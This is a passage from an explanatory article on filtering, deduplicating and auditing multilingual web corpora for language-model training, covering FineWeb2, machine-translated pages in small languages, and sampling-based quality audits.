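The number of copies of a document can also indicate its quality. When building FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues recorded the size of each duplicate group and measured how often their quality filters rejected documents from groups of each size. In French and most other languages they checked, the filters most often rejected pages with no copies and pages with a great many. Pages with a moderate number of copies were generally better, so they repeat those pages in training, a step they call rehydration.

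How many times a document appears depends on how often the filters reject documents from groups of the same size. Suppose the filters reject 40% of all documents but only 20% of those from groups of three, the lowest rate for any group size. Documents from groups of three then appear ten times, while those from group sizes with a rate above 40% appear once. A group size with a rate of 30%, halfway between, gets a weight of about 5.5.

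Penedo and colleagues measured the effect of each step by training models on 350 billion tokens in six languages. Removing duplicates changed the average benchmark score by between −0.3 and +1.5 points, with slight drops in French and Thai. Rehydration then added 1.0 to 1.8 points in every language. All six languages have at least tens of millions of documents, but a corpus of a few hundred pages has too few groups of duplicates of each size to estimate rejection rates reliably, and repeating pages ten times would increase the risk of overfitting.

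### Rules that assume English

Most of FineWeb2's quality rules come from two English datasets. The rules reject a page if too many of its lines lack end punctuation or if its lines are very short. They also reject a page if its average word is unusually long or short, if too many of its words contain no letters, or if it keeps repeating the same lines or phrases.

Nearly all of these rules rely on some fact about English. Chinese words are shorter than English ones, and German words are longer. Many web pages in informal Arabic have no end punctuation, so Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, dropped the end-punctuation requirement for Arabic. They point out that FineWeb2 adjusts the numbers in its rules but keeps the rules, which were designed for English.

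One common test requires a document to contain at least two words from a list of very frequent ones, such as "the" and "of", because menus and gibberish rarely contain them. The English list has eight words. German has several forms of "the", including "der", "die" and "das", so a list of the same length would cover less of the language. Penedo and colleagues therefore listed every word above a set frequency in each language's Wikipedia, and lowered the threshold if that gave fewer than eight words. If the source text is not clean, words from other languages can enter the list, as English words did in Dagbani's.

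FineWeb2 applies some limits unchanged to every language, including a minimum of 50 words per page. Inuktitut often expresses in one word what takes a whole phrase in English, so this rule discards some Inuktitut pages that would be long enough to keep if they were written in English.

MADLAD-400's rules for filtering sentences have similar problems. Kudugunta and colleagues marked a sentence as questionable if it had under 20 or over 500 characters, if over half of its words began with a capital letter, or if over 20% of its characters were digits, brackets and similar symbols. They also marked sentences that didn't match the document's language or that matched a list of known junk patterns. They removed documents in which more than 20% of sentences were questionable. The capitals test is meant to catch lists of names and products, but it catches nothing in Hindi, Arabic or Thai, which have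 no capital letters. Kudugunta and colleagues call the length test a bad rule for languages such as Chinese, where a complete sentence can easily have fewer than 20 characters.

### Adapting the thresholds automatically

Nobody can tune these rules by hand for over a thousand languages, so Penedo and colleagues compared several formulas that adapt an English threshold to another language using that language's statistics.

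An invented example shows how much the formulas can differ. Suppose English pages have an average word length of 5 characters, and the English rule removes pages that average over 8. A second language has 10,000 pages, with an average word length of 8 characters. In both languages, the page averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | How it sets the threshold | Threshold | Pages removed |
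|---|---|---|---|
| English value | Leaves it unchanged | 8.0 | 5,000 |
| Same fraction | Removes the fraction that the English rule removes in English | 11.0 | about 14 |
| Distance from the mean | Uses the same number of standard deviations from the mean as in English | 11.0 | about 14 |
| Fixed tail | Removes the most extreme 10% | 9.3 | 1,000 |
| Ratio of medians | Multiplies the English value by the ratio of the two medians | 12.8 | 0 |

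Cutting off a fixed tail removes about 70 times as many pages as setting a cutoff by distance from the mean, though both methods adapt to the language. Two methods give the same value, 11.0, only because the curves have the same shape. Real statistics are often lopsided, and these two methods would then give different values.

The choice of reference text also matters. Penedo and colleagues calculated thresholds from the crawl and from each language's Wikipedia. They excluded any combination of method, reference text and rule group if a single rule would have removed over 75% of the data in any language, or if the combination would have removed nothing. The unchanged English thresholds failed this check for both the line rules and the word rules.

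That left 23 options, including no filtering. The team trained one model per option in each of nine languages, 207 in all, using 29 billion tokens per model. They ranked the options by benchmark score within each language, then averaged the ranks across languages. A lower rank is better, and the worst possible is 8 for line and word rules and 7 for repetition rules.

| Rules | Best method | Reference text | Average rank | Rank without filtering | Crawl text removed |
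|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | Fixed 10% tail | Wikipedia | 3.00 | 7.00 | 40% |
| Words | Same fraction | Wikipedia | 3.22 | 6.33 | 47% |
| Repetition | Distance from the mean | Crawl | 2.22 | 6.22 | 26% |

The 10% tail removed 40% of the crawl because the 10% is measured on Wikipedia, which has far fewer badly formatted pages, and because several rules apply at once. Filtering clearly helped, since the unfiltered data ranked last or close to last in all three groups. The evidence for which methods work best is weaker. For line rules, the fixed tail's average rank of 3.00 was only slightly better than the 3.56 for the same-fraction method on Wikipedia, and each rank is based on one short training run per language.

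All nine test languages have a Wikipedia, so the experiment also leaves out the languages for which automatic thresholds matter most. For a language without a Wikipedia, FineWeb2 uses GlotLID's training text to set the thresholds it would otherwise base on Wikipedia. For many small languages that text is largely Bible translation, so web pages are judged normal or not by the typical word lengths and line endings of scripture. This could favour religious pages over news or conversation, but Penedo and colleagues did not test whether it does.

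### Lists of forbidden words

Removing text that contains words on a blocklist requires someone who knows how people use those words. For translation training, Kudugunta and colleagues tried lists of "toxic" words from No Language Left Behind, a translation project at Meta. The filter flagged sentence pairs in which a listed word appeared on one side but had no match on the other, a sign of a bad or offensive translation. In 40 languages, it flagged more than 3% of the data.

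The filter removed a lot of pornography in Chinese and Korean, but in most other languages it removed harmless sentences containing words that only look like offensive ones. The data for Indonesian, Urdu, Tajik, Persian and Norwegian included translations of the Qur'an, and the lists contained words such as "mercy", "purity" and "kafir" (unbeliever). Kudugunta and colleagues concluded that the filter was unusable for most languages. They found this in parallel text, so the result does not show how much the same lists would remove from a web crawl.

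A list based on the data itself worked better. The Mandarin part of MADLAD-400 contained so much pornography that the team read samples and collected phrases typical of those pages. Removing every document that contained one of the phrases cut the number of documents by 17% and the file size by 56%. Writing such a list requires people who read the language and enough text for patterns to emerge.

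### Filters trained on examples

Rules can detect broken pages but not dull or uninformative ones. To find those, developers train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to score text. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, did this for 20 languages in FineWeb2 and called the result FineWeb2-HQ.

For each language, the classifier's good examples are up to 80,000 documents from exam questions, human-written instructions and answers, and similar collections. Its bad examples are an equal number of random FineWeb2 documents, on the assumption that most web pages are neither well structured nor informative. One version of the classifier uses fastText. Another passes the first 512 tokens of each document through XLM-RoBERTa, an older language model that covers 100 languages, and trains a small neural network on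 the output. The dataset builder then keeps the highest-scoring documents, up to a chosen percentage of the total.

Billion-parameter models trained on the filtered text matched those trained on unfiltered FineWeb2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with as little as 15% of the training tokens. The filter's examples of good text included MMLU questions, which favours the filtered text on this test, but scores on other benchmarks also rose.

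The method needs many good examples, a language model that covers the language, and enough text that the builder can discard most of it. Messmer and colleagues stopped at 20 languages because document counts fall quickly after that. The smallest of the 20 in FineWeb2 is Danish, with 45 million documents. Stricter classifiers discard more. *DAiSy* (2026) applies a multilingual version of a classifier for educational value to six large languages and keeps only the 1.56% of documents that score at least 3 out of 5. The same pass rate would leave about 27 of the 1,700 documents in MADLAD-400's median language.

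### Treating bad pages as outliers

Anomaly detection needs no examples of good text. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *DCAD-2000*, describe each document by eight numbers:

- its length in words
- the share of repeated character sequences
- the share of repeated words
- the share of special characters
- the share of very common words
- the share of words on a blocklist
- the language identifier's confidence
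- its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts the text

An algorithm called Isolation Forest then picks one of these numbers at random, splits the documents at a random value, and repeats this until every document is on its own. Unusual documents separate after only a few splits. The algorithm builds many such trees and gives each document the score

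2^(−*h*/*c*)

where *h* is the average number of splits it took to isolate the document and *c* is the average expected for a dataset of that size. Scores closer to 1 indicate odder documents, and the filter removes those above a cutoff.

Shen and colleagues removed about 7.7% of documents across 2,282 languages, many of them from corpora that others had already cleaned. They then continued training a small Llama model on differently cleaned text in nine languages. Anomaly detection beat fixed thresholds in eight and tied in Telugu. The largest gain was in Swahili, from 0.13 to 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same method scores 0.18 for Thai in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.21 in another, so small differences mean little.

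For the smallest languages, several of the eight numbers carry little information. A language without a Wikipedia has no model to measure perplexity, so Shen and colleagues gave all of its documents the same perplexity, 500, which cannot help separate good pages from bad. The blocklists come partly from the same Meta project whose lists flagged the Qur'an translations, so scripture may look more anomalous than it should.

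The method also relies on most of the text being good. DCAD-2000 takes nearly half of its documents from FineWeb2, where some corpora, such as the Gilaki one, are still mostly in other languages. In that corpus, the algorithm may remove the genuine Gilaki instead of the other languages.

### Keeping what several corpora share

Alrashed and Orabona argue that a page is probably good if several teams with different filters have all kept it. Their method, MixMinMatch, combines existing corpora, runs MinHash across all of them, and keeps one document from each duplicate group that contains pages from at least two corpora. Builders who combine corpora have to remove duplicates anyway, so identifying pages that appear in several corpora takes almost no extra work.

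For Arabic, they combined seven corpora with 301 billion tokens after basic filtering. Removing duplicates left 178 billion, of which 54 billion came from groups found in two or more corpora. They compared models trained on equal amounts of text:

| Language | Best single corpus | All text without duplicates | Text found in two or more corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.161 |
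| Turkish | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Hindi | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.087 |

Keeping only text that appeared in more than one corpus helped in Arabic, made almost no difference in Turkish and did not help in Hindi, where most of the gain came from combining the corpora. In Arabic, the shared text also beat FineWeb2-HQ, and selecting it did not require running a classifier over every page.

Text found in only one corpus is not necessarily worse. ArabicWeb24, which used filters made for Arabic, was the best single source, even though 94% of its documents remained after duplicates across corpora were removed. Agreement between corpora is also weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because the seven corpora are not all independent. CulturaX was built from mC4 and OSCAR. The largest overlap in the Arabic data is between CulturaX and the C4 family, which includes mC4, so it comes partly from one team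 reusing another's work.

Languages outside the largest two hundred have few corpora to compare. FineWeb2 and GlotCC cover many of them, but both use GlotLID to label languages, so they would share many of its mistakes, including English pages labelled as a small language.

### Cleaning one language at a time: Somali

A speaker of a language can choose cleaning tools for it and check the results. Dahir, who speaks Somali, combined Somali text from Wikipedia, the second version of HPLT, and CC100, an older crawl-based dataset. Cleaning the text took about an hour on a laptop and removed 40% of the documents.

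| Stage | Documents left | Removed | Share removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined sources | 1,372,052 | | |
| Exact duplicates | 1,182,360 | 189,692 | 13.8% |
| Character repair and 50-word minimum | 1,080,040 | 102,320 | 8.7% |
| Language check | 1,077,804 | 2,236 | 0.2% |
| Near-duplicates | 963,908 | 113,896 | 10.6% |
| Quality filter | 819,322 | 144,586 | 15.0% |

Duplicates account for more than half of the loss. The language check removed very little because the sources had already been through language identifiers, and most of what it removed was English. For this check, Dahir used langdetect, the program that had done best in the Somali test, and then ran GlotLID to look for Maay, a close relative of Somali. GlotLID found no Maay documents, so the corpus covers only standard Somali.

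Dahir's quality filter compares each page with Somali Wikipedia. No one has labelled Somali pages as good or bad, so Dahir could not train a classifier like the one behind FineWeb2-HQ. Dahir collected every five-character sequence in 2,221 Somali Wikipedia articles of at least 200 words, about 828,000 sequences in all. A page's score is the share of its sequences that are on this list. Dahir removed the lowest-scoring 15% of pages, those with scores below about 90%.

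The 15% was a choice, so it doesn't show that 15% of the pages were bad. Unfamiliar names lower a page's score, and Dahir notes that news articles with many of them score lower. The filter even removed a fifth of the remaining Wikipedia articles. These must have been shorter articles, because the longer ones supplied the list and should score 100%. Over all stages, Wikipedia lost 59% of its articles, a larger share than either crawled source lost.

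Dahir read 20 random documents from the finished corpus and judged them all to be well-formed Somali. With a sample that small, up to about 14% of the corpus could still be bad. Dahir has not yet trained a language model on the text, but did train two tokenizers (programs that split words into tokens), one on the cleaned corpus and one on the original HPLT text. Both used about 1.54 tokens per Somali word, so cleaning made no difference on that measure.

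## Machine-translated and bot-written pages

A page can be in the right language, have no broken characters and not duplicate any other page in its corpus, yet contain nothing that a speaker of the language wrote. A website owner may have run an English article through a translation system, or a bot (a program that edits a site automatically) may have copied entries from another language. A weak translation system produces text that uses the language's words but has incorrect grammar or makes no sense.

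Filters for web-crawled text can miss bad machine translations because they measure a text's form, while the errors are in its meaning. Suppose an ad-funded site machine-translates an English article with tips for boat owners into Somali. A language identifier gives the page a high score because it contains Somali letter sequences. The sentences keep roughly the length and punctuation of the English, so rules about lines and words don't flag them. MinHash doesn't flag the page as a duplicate because it shares no runs of words with the English original.

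If a language's Wikipedia is full of bad translations, filters that use Wikipedia as a model of good text, such as FineWeb2's and Dahir's, will favour pages with the same faults.

### Sentences that appear in many languages

Translating a page into twenty languages is expensive with human translators but almost free with software, so a sentence that exists in many languages is more likely to be machine-translated. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues used this signal, which they call multi-way parallelism, in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024).

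Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl snapshots dated December 2017 to February 2020. The pairs were found with LASER, a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with the same meaning get similar lists in any language. They then merged pairs that had a sentence in common. If "hello" is paired with Spanish "hola" in one place and with Portuguese "olá" in another, the three form one group. Removing duplicates left 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, in 2.2 billion groups.

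| Languages in the group | Share of groups | Share of sentences | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 74.5 |
| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% | 72.7 |
| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% | 70.4 |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% | 68.3 |

Groups of three or more languages hold 57.1% of the translated sentences. Translation quality was scored with CometQE, a model that predicts how people would rate a translation, on samples of a million sentence pairs in each of eight translation directions among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. In all eight directions, quality fell as the number of languages in a group rose, and sentence length did not explain the drop.

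The ten languages with the most text in ccMatrix had an average group size of 4.0, and the ten with the least had 8.6. Mass translation adds similar amounts of text to every language, regardless of how much it already has. A site that publishes 10,000 articles in fifty languages adds little to the Russian data, which includes 699 million documents in FineWeb2. In a language whose speakers have put only a few thousand pages online, the same articles would outnumber those pages.

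The articles that sites translate in bulk are also poor to begin with, so even a perfect translation system would have filled the smaller languages with low-quality material. Thompson and colleagues had professional linguists sort 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences that appeared in two languages and 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more. When the team looked up 100 sentences from the second group online, most came from articles that took little effort or expertise to write, on subjects such as deciding to be happy. The articles showed no signs of translation into English, so the team concluded that they were probably written in English to earn advertising money and then translated.

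Nobody labelled these sentences as human or machine work, so the main evidence for machine translation is the falling quality scores, which all come from large languages. Thompson and colleagues also conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in lower-resourced languages, but the evidence for this is thinner. They had total sentence counts for only the 54 languages with the most text, so they could not calculate the share of sentences with a translation for the other 36. That share was 9.4% in English and 17.5% in French, but these figures include originals and human translations.

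The way ccMatrix was built may inflate the figures too. LASER rated machine translations about 3% closer to the source than human ones on average, so it probably selected more of them. Crawlers also follow links from a page to its versions in other languages. The 90 languages tend to be ones with translation systems. Most of the world's languages had no such system at the time, so this particular problem did not affect them.

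Newer figures instead measure the share of "unnatural" documents. For HPLT 3.0, in 2025, Oepen and colleagues asked readers to mark such documents, which included keyword lists for search engines, pages of boilerplate and very obvious machine translation. The estimated share was 0 to 5% in Yoruba, 2 to 8% in Asturian and 24 to 30% in Czech. These ranges account for sample size but not for disagreement between readers. One Czech reader marked 34% of documents as unnatural, and another marked 1%. Machine translations that looked natural would not be counted. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, November 2026) still listed measuring machine translation in real datasets as future work.

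### The Greenlandic Wikipedia and other small editions

Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers, but its Wikipedia never had more than one or two contributors from Greenland. On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close it. According to the committee's statement, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, most articles were short or unintelligible. Some text came from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, more recently, tools such as Google Translate, and was often nonsense. The only active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to keep finding and deleting such text. The committee cited the risk of harm to the language and decided to move whatever was worth keeping to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trial editions.

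Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which summarises a September 2025 report by MIT Technology Review, attributes much of the Greenlandic Wikipedia to people who did not speak the language. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic only to people who don't know it, which would include nearly everyone who builds a corpus of a thousand languages.

Closing an edition doesn't remove its pages from existing crawls. FineWeb2, for example, uses snapshots that end in April 2024, so any Greenlandic articles in them are still there.

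Newer translation tools make mistakes that read more fluently. Holwerda (2026), in *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a report by the news site 404 Media that Wikipedia editors had restricted some contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, and that the translations had added false statements. A reader who knows the language can spot bad grammar at once, but has to check the source to find an invented claim.

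Wikipedia matters here because some languages have little else online. Oepen and colleagues found that it supplies 85% of the Santali documents in HPLT 3.0, 76% of the Ligurian, 46% of the Kashmiri in Arabic script and 33% of the Asturian. The quality of the Santali corpus therefore depends largely on the quality of Santali Wikipedia. Oepen and colleagues do not report how many of the Wikipedia articles are machine-translated, and a small Wikipedia can be the careful work of a few speakers.

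### Copied names in Wikidata

Wikidata has a similar problem with names. Each entry, such as one for a person or a city, can have labels in hundreds of languages, and developers use these labels to build name lists and to train programs that convert names between scripts. Lignos and colleagues found that only 269 of the 539 Tigrinya labels were in Ge'ez script. The other 270 were in Latin script, and nearly half of the 539 were identical to the English labels. Names of people made up 245 of the Latin-script labels but only 36 of those in Ge'ez.

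A common cleaning rule keeps only the labels written in the most frequent script. For Tigrinya, this rule would keep the 270 Latin-script labels and delete all the correct ones.

Inuktitut had many more labels, 25,222, but only 429 were in the official syllabic script, and 97% of all labels matched the English. Lignos and colleagues presume that bots copied them, though they did not check the editing history. Asturian has at most 450,000 speakers but had over 5 million labels, more than any language except English, Dutch and Spanish. Of these, 97% also matched the English, but this is much weaker evidence of copying than in Inuktitut, because people's names are usually spelled the same in English and Asturian, and 93.5% of the Spanish labels matched as well. The number of Asturian labels is better evidence that few people wrote them.

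Copied labels can also make a model look better than it is. If a test of Inuktitut names consists mostly of English names, a model that can process only English will do well on it.

### Detecting machine translation

The easiest way to detect machine-translated pages is to check their code. Many sites use plug-ins that translate pages automatically and leave recognisable traces, and HPLT's second version dropped pages with such traces. The builders of ParaCrawl, a collection of parallel text, told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules of this kind removed most of the text they had collected in lower-resourced languages that popular translation systems cover. No one has published an error rate for these rules, and they cannot catch text that someone has machine-translated elsewhere and pasted in, as happens on Wikipedia.

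Thompson and colleagues also suggest filtering by multi-way parallelism. This method needs a large crawl in many languages, and its error rate is also unknown. It would discard good human translations that exist in many languages, especially the Bible. Only 5.4% of the English sentences in groups of eight or more languages were religious, but a small language could lose a far greater share of its text.

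A third approach is to judge the text alone. Yemanberhan and colleagues tested whether detectors could distinguish human translations from machine translations, using English sentences that people and four open models had each translated into Swahili and Afrikaans. They asked three chatbots from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4) to decide without being given any examples. They also trained two classifiers, based on the language models mDeBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 labelled sentences per language. The classifiers judged either single sentences or passages of up to 300 tokens, usually two to five sentences.

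The table gives the range across the chatbots or classifiers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of machine translations that a detector flags and the share of human translations that it does not flag, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test text | Machine translations the chatbots found | Human translations the chatbots wrongly flagged | Classifiers on sentences, balanced accuracy | Classifiers on passages, balanced accuracy |
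|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, FLORES+ | 14–27% | 23–27% | 64–66% | 73–75% |
| Swahili, conversational | 37–46% | 17–23% | 55–59% | 62–84% |
| Afrikaans, FLORES+ | 23–31% | 18–22% | 64–67% | 87–97% |
| Afrikaans, conversational | 24–33% | 19–21% | 67–75% | 80–94% |

The chatbots were close to useless at detecting machine translation. On the Swahili FLORES+ sentences, GPT-5 flagged 25% of the human translations as machine-translated, but only 14% of the actual machine translations. Giving the chatbots six labelled examples did not reliably help.

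Suppose 200 of 1,000 Swahili pages are machine-translated, and a filter has the same error rates as Claude had on conversational Swahili, the test in the table where the chatbots found the most machine translations. The filter would remove 74 of the machine-translated pages and 136 of the genuine ones, so the share of machine translation would fall only from 20% to 16%. The better classifier scored 84% on passages of the same text. If it is equally accurate on both kinds of page, it would reduce the share to about 5% by removing 168 machine-translated pages, but it would also remove 128 genuine ones, or 16% of the genuine pages.

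Good machine translations are the hardest to detect. With six examples, the chatbots found about 45% of the lowest-quality translations but only 15 to 17% of the best. On passages, the mDeBERTa classifier found 88% of the worst and 55% of the best, while XLM-RoBERTa stayed between 80% and 83%. A corpus builder may not mind missing the best translations, since the worst ones probably do the most damage.

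Error rates are likely to be higher on a real crawl than in the table, because the web contains the output of free translation tools going back to 1997 and the classifiers do worse on systems they were not trained on. In English and Spanish, they found 6 to 12 percentage points fewer machine-translated passages when the translations came from such systems. The team did not run this test for Swahili or Afrikaans. All the human text in the experiment was translated, so it's not known how often the classifiers would flag pages that speakers wrote from scratch.

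### The publish, crawl and train loop

Many people who work on small languages worry that bad translations reinforce themselves:

1. A translation system that has learned from very little text produces poor output in a language.
2. Someone publishes the output on a website or on Wikipedia.
3. A crawler collects the page, and the filters keep it.
4. Developers train a new model on the resulting corpus, and the model learns the mistakes.
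5. People use that model to publish more text, and the cycle starts again.

The evidence for the first two steps is good, though much of it is indirect. The Language Committee described both steps for Greenlandic but gave no count of bad articles. Thompson and colleagues measured how often translations recur across languages, but measured translation quality only for large languages.

Part of the third step is certain, because all the sentences in ccMatrix came from Common Crawl. It is unknown how many machine-translated pages get through the filters of a current dataset. Wikipedia's high share of some corpora shows only that bad Wikipedia articles would have a large effect.

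Experiments on the fourth step have mostly supported using translated text. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. They trained models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using either the translations or the native text in HPLT's second version. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the model trained on translations matched the native-text model's final score after 28 billion tokens and finished about 15% ahead. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) cites earlier studies on Arabic and Indian languages in which translated text did about as well as native text.

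These results do not show that the loop is harmless. Idahl and colleagues translated excellent English pages into languages that translation systems handle well, whereas the loop starts with poor articles and a weak translation system. The two sets of training text also differed in their sources and filters, so some of the gain may come from better content. The team trained each model only once. On Norwegian tests of idioms and local knowledge, native text still gave better results.

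The benchmarks may also miss the damage that bad translation does. Idahl and colleagues compared Swedish models trained on the output of three translation systems and found almost no difference in their benchmark scores. But when they had a language model judge the fluency of the models' writing, the ranking matched the quality of the translation systems. Most benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model can score well on them without being able to write fluently.

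Researchers still need to test the fourth step by training models on a small language's corpus with and without its weak machine translations. The fifth step would take longer to test, because they would have to follow the same language through at least two generations of models and crawls.

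## Auditing a corpus by hand

Builders rarely know how often their filters and detectors make mistakes in a small language, but they can measure the quality of the finished corpus directly by reading a random sample. Labelling 100 lines takes between two minutes and two hours. Auditors have found corpora with millions of sentences in which every line they read was unusable.

### Drawing and labelling a sample

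Several later audits use the method that Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Quality at a Glance*. With some additions from newer work, it has five steps:

1. Draw 100 lines or documents at random from the whole corpus, or take everything if it has fewer. The first 100 in a file are not a random sample. HPLT 3.0, for example, groups its documents by quality score.
2. Give the sample to someone who reads the language, without saying where each text came from. When Burchell and colleagues compared older and newer crawls, they showed their annotators only the text, so that no one could favour a particular crawl.
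3. Give each line one code from a fixed list.
4. Calculate each code's share of the sample and the margin of error.
5. Keep the corpus, repair it, rename it or drop it.

The list has six codes:

| Code | Meaning | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| CC | Natural text of about five words or more | Yes |
| CS | A single word or short phrase | Yes |
| CB | Boilerplate, meaning formulaic or automatically generated text of little use | Yes |
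| X | Both sentences are in the right languages but do not match (parallel text only) | No |
| WL | Wrong language | No |
| NL | Not language, such as code, broken characters or a name on its own | No |

Kreutzer and colleagues admitted in their instructions that it is often unclear what counts as boilerplate, and this ambiguity can decide an audit's result. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, applied the same codes to corpora of Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. Of 100 samples from CulturaX, 7 were usable text and 93 were boilerplate, almost all of it bot-written Wikipedia entries about towns and stations. Counting boilerplate as correct raises the share of correct samples from 7% to 100%, so an audit should report boilerplate separately.

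### Sampling error

Suppose 50 of the 100 lines are correct. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of correct lines in the sample and *n* is the number of lines. Here it comes to 9.8 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 40% and 60%. The size of the corpus does not appear in the formula. A sample of 100 lines is as informative about ten million sentences as about ten thousand.

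The formula breaks down when the sample has no correct lines at all, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true share of correct lines were *p*, the probability of drawing *n* bad lines in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest share that is still plausible:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If 3% of the lines in a corpus are bad, a random sample of 100 lines has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. With a sample of only 20 documents, about 14% of the documents must be bad for the same chance. So although the 20 documents sampled from Dahir's Somali corpus were clean, up to 14% of the corpus could still be bad.

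| Sample size | Margin of error if half are correct | Highest plausible share if none are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 14% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 0.3% |

A sample of 100 lines is enough to expose a badly contaminated corpus but often misses rarer problems. A defect that affects 1% of lines will be missing from 37% of such samples. An auditor needs 299 lines to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

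These figures assume that each line is an independent draw. A hundred lines from ten pages are less informative than a hundred lines from a hundred pages, because lines on the same page usually share a language and a source. The margin of error also leaves out disagreement between auditors, which can be far larger than the sampling error. This was the case when two Czech readers judged how natural the text in HPLT 3.0 was.

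### The audit of 205 corpora

Before this audit, dataset builders had mostly tested their data in a few large languages. The builders of CCAligned, for example, had people check its page pairs in six languages and reported that over 90% matched. Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers who together were proficient in about 70 languages. The volunteers labelled up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora in five datasets, with one person per line. The team asked them to be lenient and accept a line if most of it was in the right language or if a translation conveyed the general meaning, so the results are closer to an upper limit on quality.

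| Dataset | Corpora audited | No correct lines | Under 50% correct | Average by language | Average by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (parallel) | 65 | 7 | 44 | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl (parallel) | 21 | 0 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix (parallel) | 20 | 1 | 19 | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 7 | 11 | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 48 | 0 | 9 | 72% | 93% |

In 87 of the 205 corpora, less than half of the sample was correct, and in 15 none of it was. Nine of those 15 had 86 sentences or fewer, so the volunteers could read all of them. The other six had between 25,000 and 5.6 million sentences. The largest was CCAligned's corpus of Arabic in Latin letters. Based on the sample, up to 3% of its sentence pairs, or about 165,000, could still be correct.

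The two averages for mC4 differ because one weights languages by size and the other counts them equally. For example, 94% of the English sample was correct but only 33% of the Corsican. Counting these two languages equally gives an average of about 63%, while weighting them by size gives 94%, because mC4 has over 6,000 times as many English sentences. The size-weighted average of 93% is therefore a fair guide for someone training a model mainly on large languages, while the unweighted 72% is closer to what someone who picks one of the audited languages can expect. Neither figure describes all of mC4, because the team chose to audit the smallest corpora along with languages for which it had speakers.

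A count of failed corpora also doesn't show how large they are. The 11 OSCAR corpora under 50% had only 336 sentences between them, so leaving them out would remove almost no data. Four of the nine mC4 corpora under 50% were Latin-script versions of languages normally written in other scripts, such as Japanese and Russian. The other five were Hawaiian, Shona, Corsican, Luxembourgish and Marathi. Marathi has tens of millions of speakers and had 7.8 million sentences in mC4, but only 40% of its sample was correct. Much of the Shona corpus was Kinyarwanda, which the language identifier did not cover.

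Most of the errors in WikiMatrix were mismatched pairs, which made up 68% of the average sample. In many of these pairs, the two sentences had the same structure but stated different facts. One pair matched an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Each sentence is good text by itself, so someone building a monolingual Dutch corpus could keep the Dutch half.

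### Auditors who do not speak the language

Kreutzer and colleagues had no speaker of the language for many corpora, so the volunteers worked from clues. Anyone who can read a script can usually recognise text that is not language. If a sentence and its supposed translation contain different numbers, the translation is probably wrong. Searching for a sentence online often leads to the original page, which may name the language in its address or headline. In their audit of GlotCC, Kargaran and colleagues also looked for language codes in the page's HTML, country flags and contact addresses. They left out languages they still could not identify, so their results cover only the easier cases.

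To test this approach, Kreutzer and colleagues had non-speakers repeat some of the speakers' work. On CCAligned, the two groups agreed on whether a line was correct 79% of the time on average. In a corpus where almost every line is wrong, however, an auditor who marks every line as wrong will nearly always agree with the speakers. For comparison, the last column below gives the score for always choosing the more common answer, calculated from the speakers' labels.

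| Language (CCAligned) | Correct lines, by speakers' labels | Non-speaker's agreement | Agreement from always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bambara | 6% | 96% | 94% |
| Javanese | 5% | 92% | 95% |
| Spanish | 58% | 91% | 58% |
| Chinese (Taiwan) | 46% | 81% | 54% |
| Chinese (mainland) | 57% | 79% | 57% |
| Afrikaans | 63% | 77% | 63% |
| Yoruba | 35% | 72% | 65% |
| Kurdish | 37% | 71% | 63% |
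| Italian | 36% | 69% | 64% |
| Turkish | 45% | 64% | 55% |

In Spanish and the two Chinese corpora, the non-speaker beat this simple strategy by 22 to 33 points. In the other seven, the gain was at most 14 points, and in Javanese the simple strategy did better. The test supports using non-speakers to find corpora that are almost entirely bad, such as Bambara and Javanese. In the eight mixed corpora, non-speakers disagreed with speakers on 9 to 36% of lines, so their estimate of the usable share could be far off. Judging translations is also harder than recognising a language. On OSCAR, which has no translations, non-speakers agreed with speakers 98% of the time even when using all the codes, though most of the corpora in that test were either nearly all correct or full of obvious junk.

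### Wrong language codes

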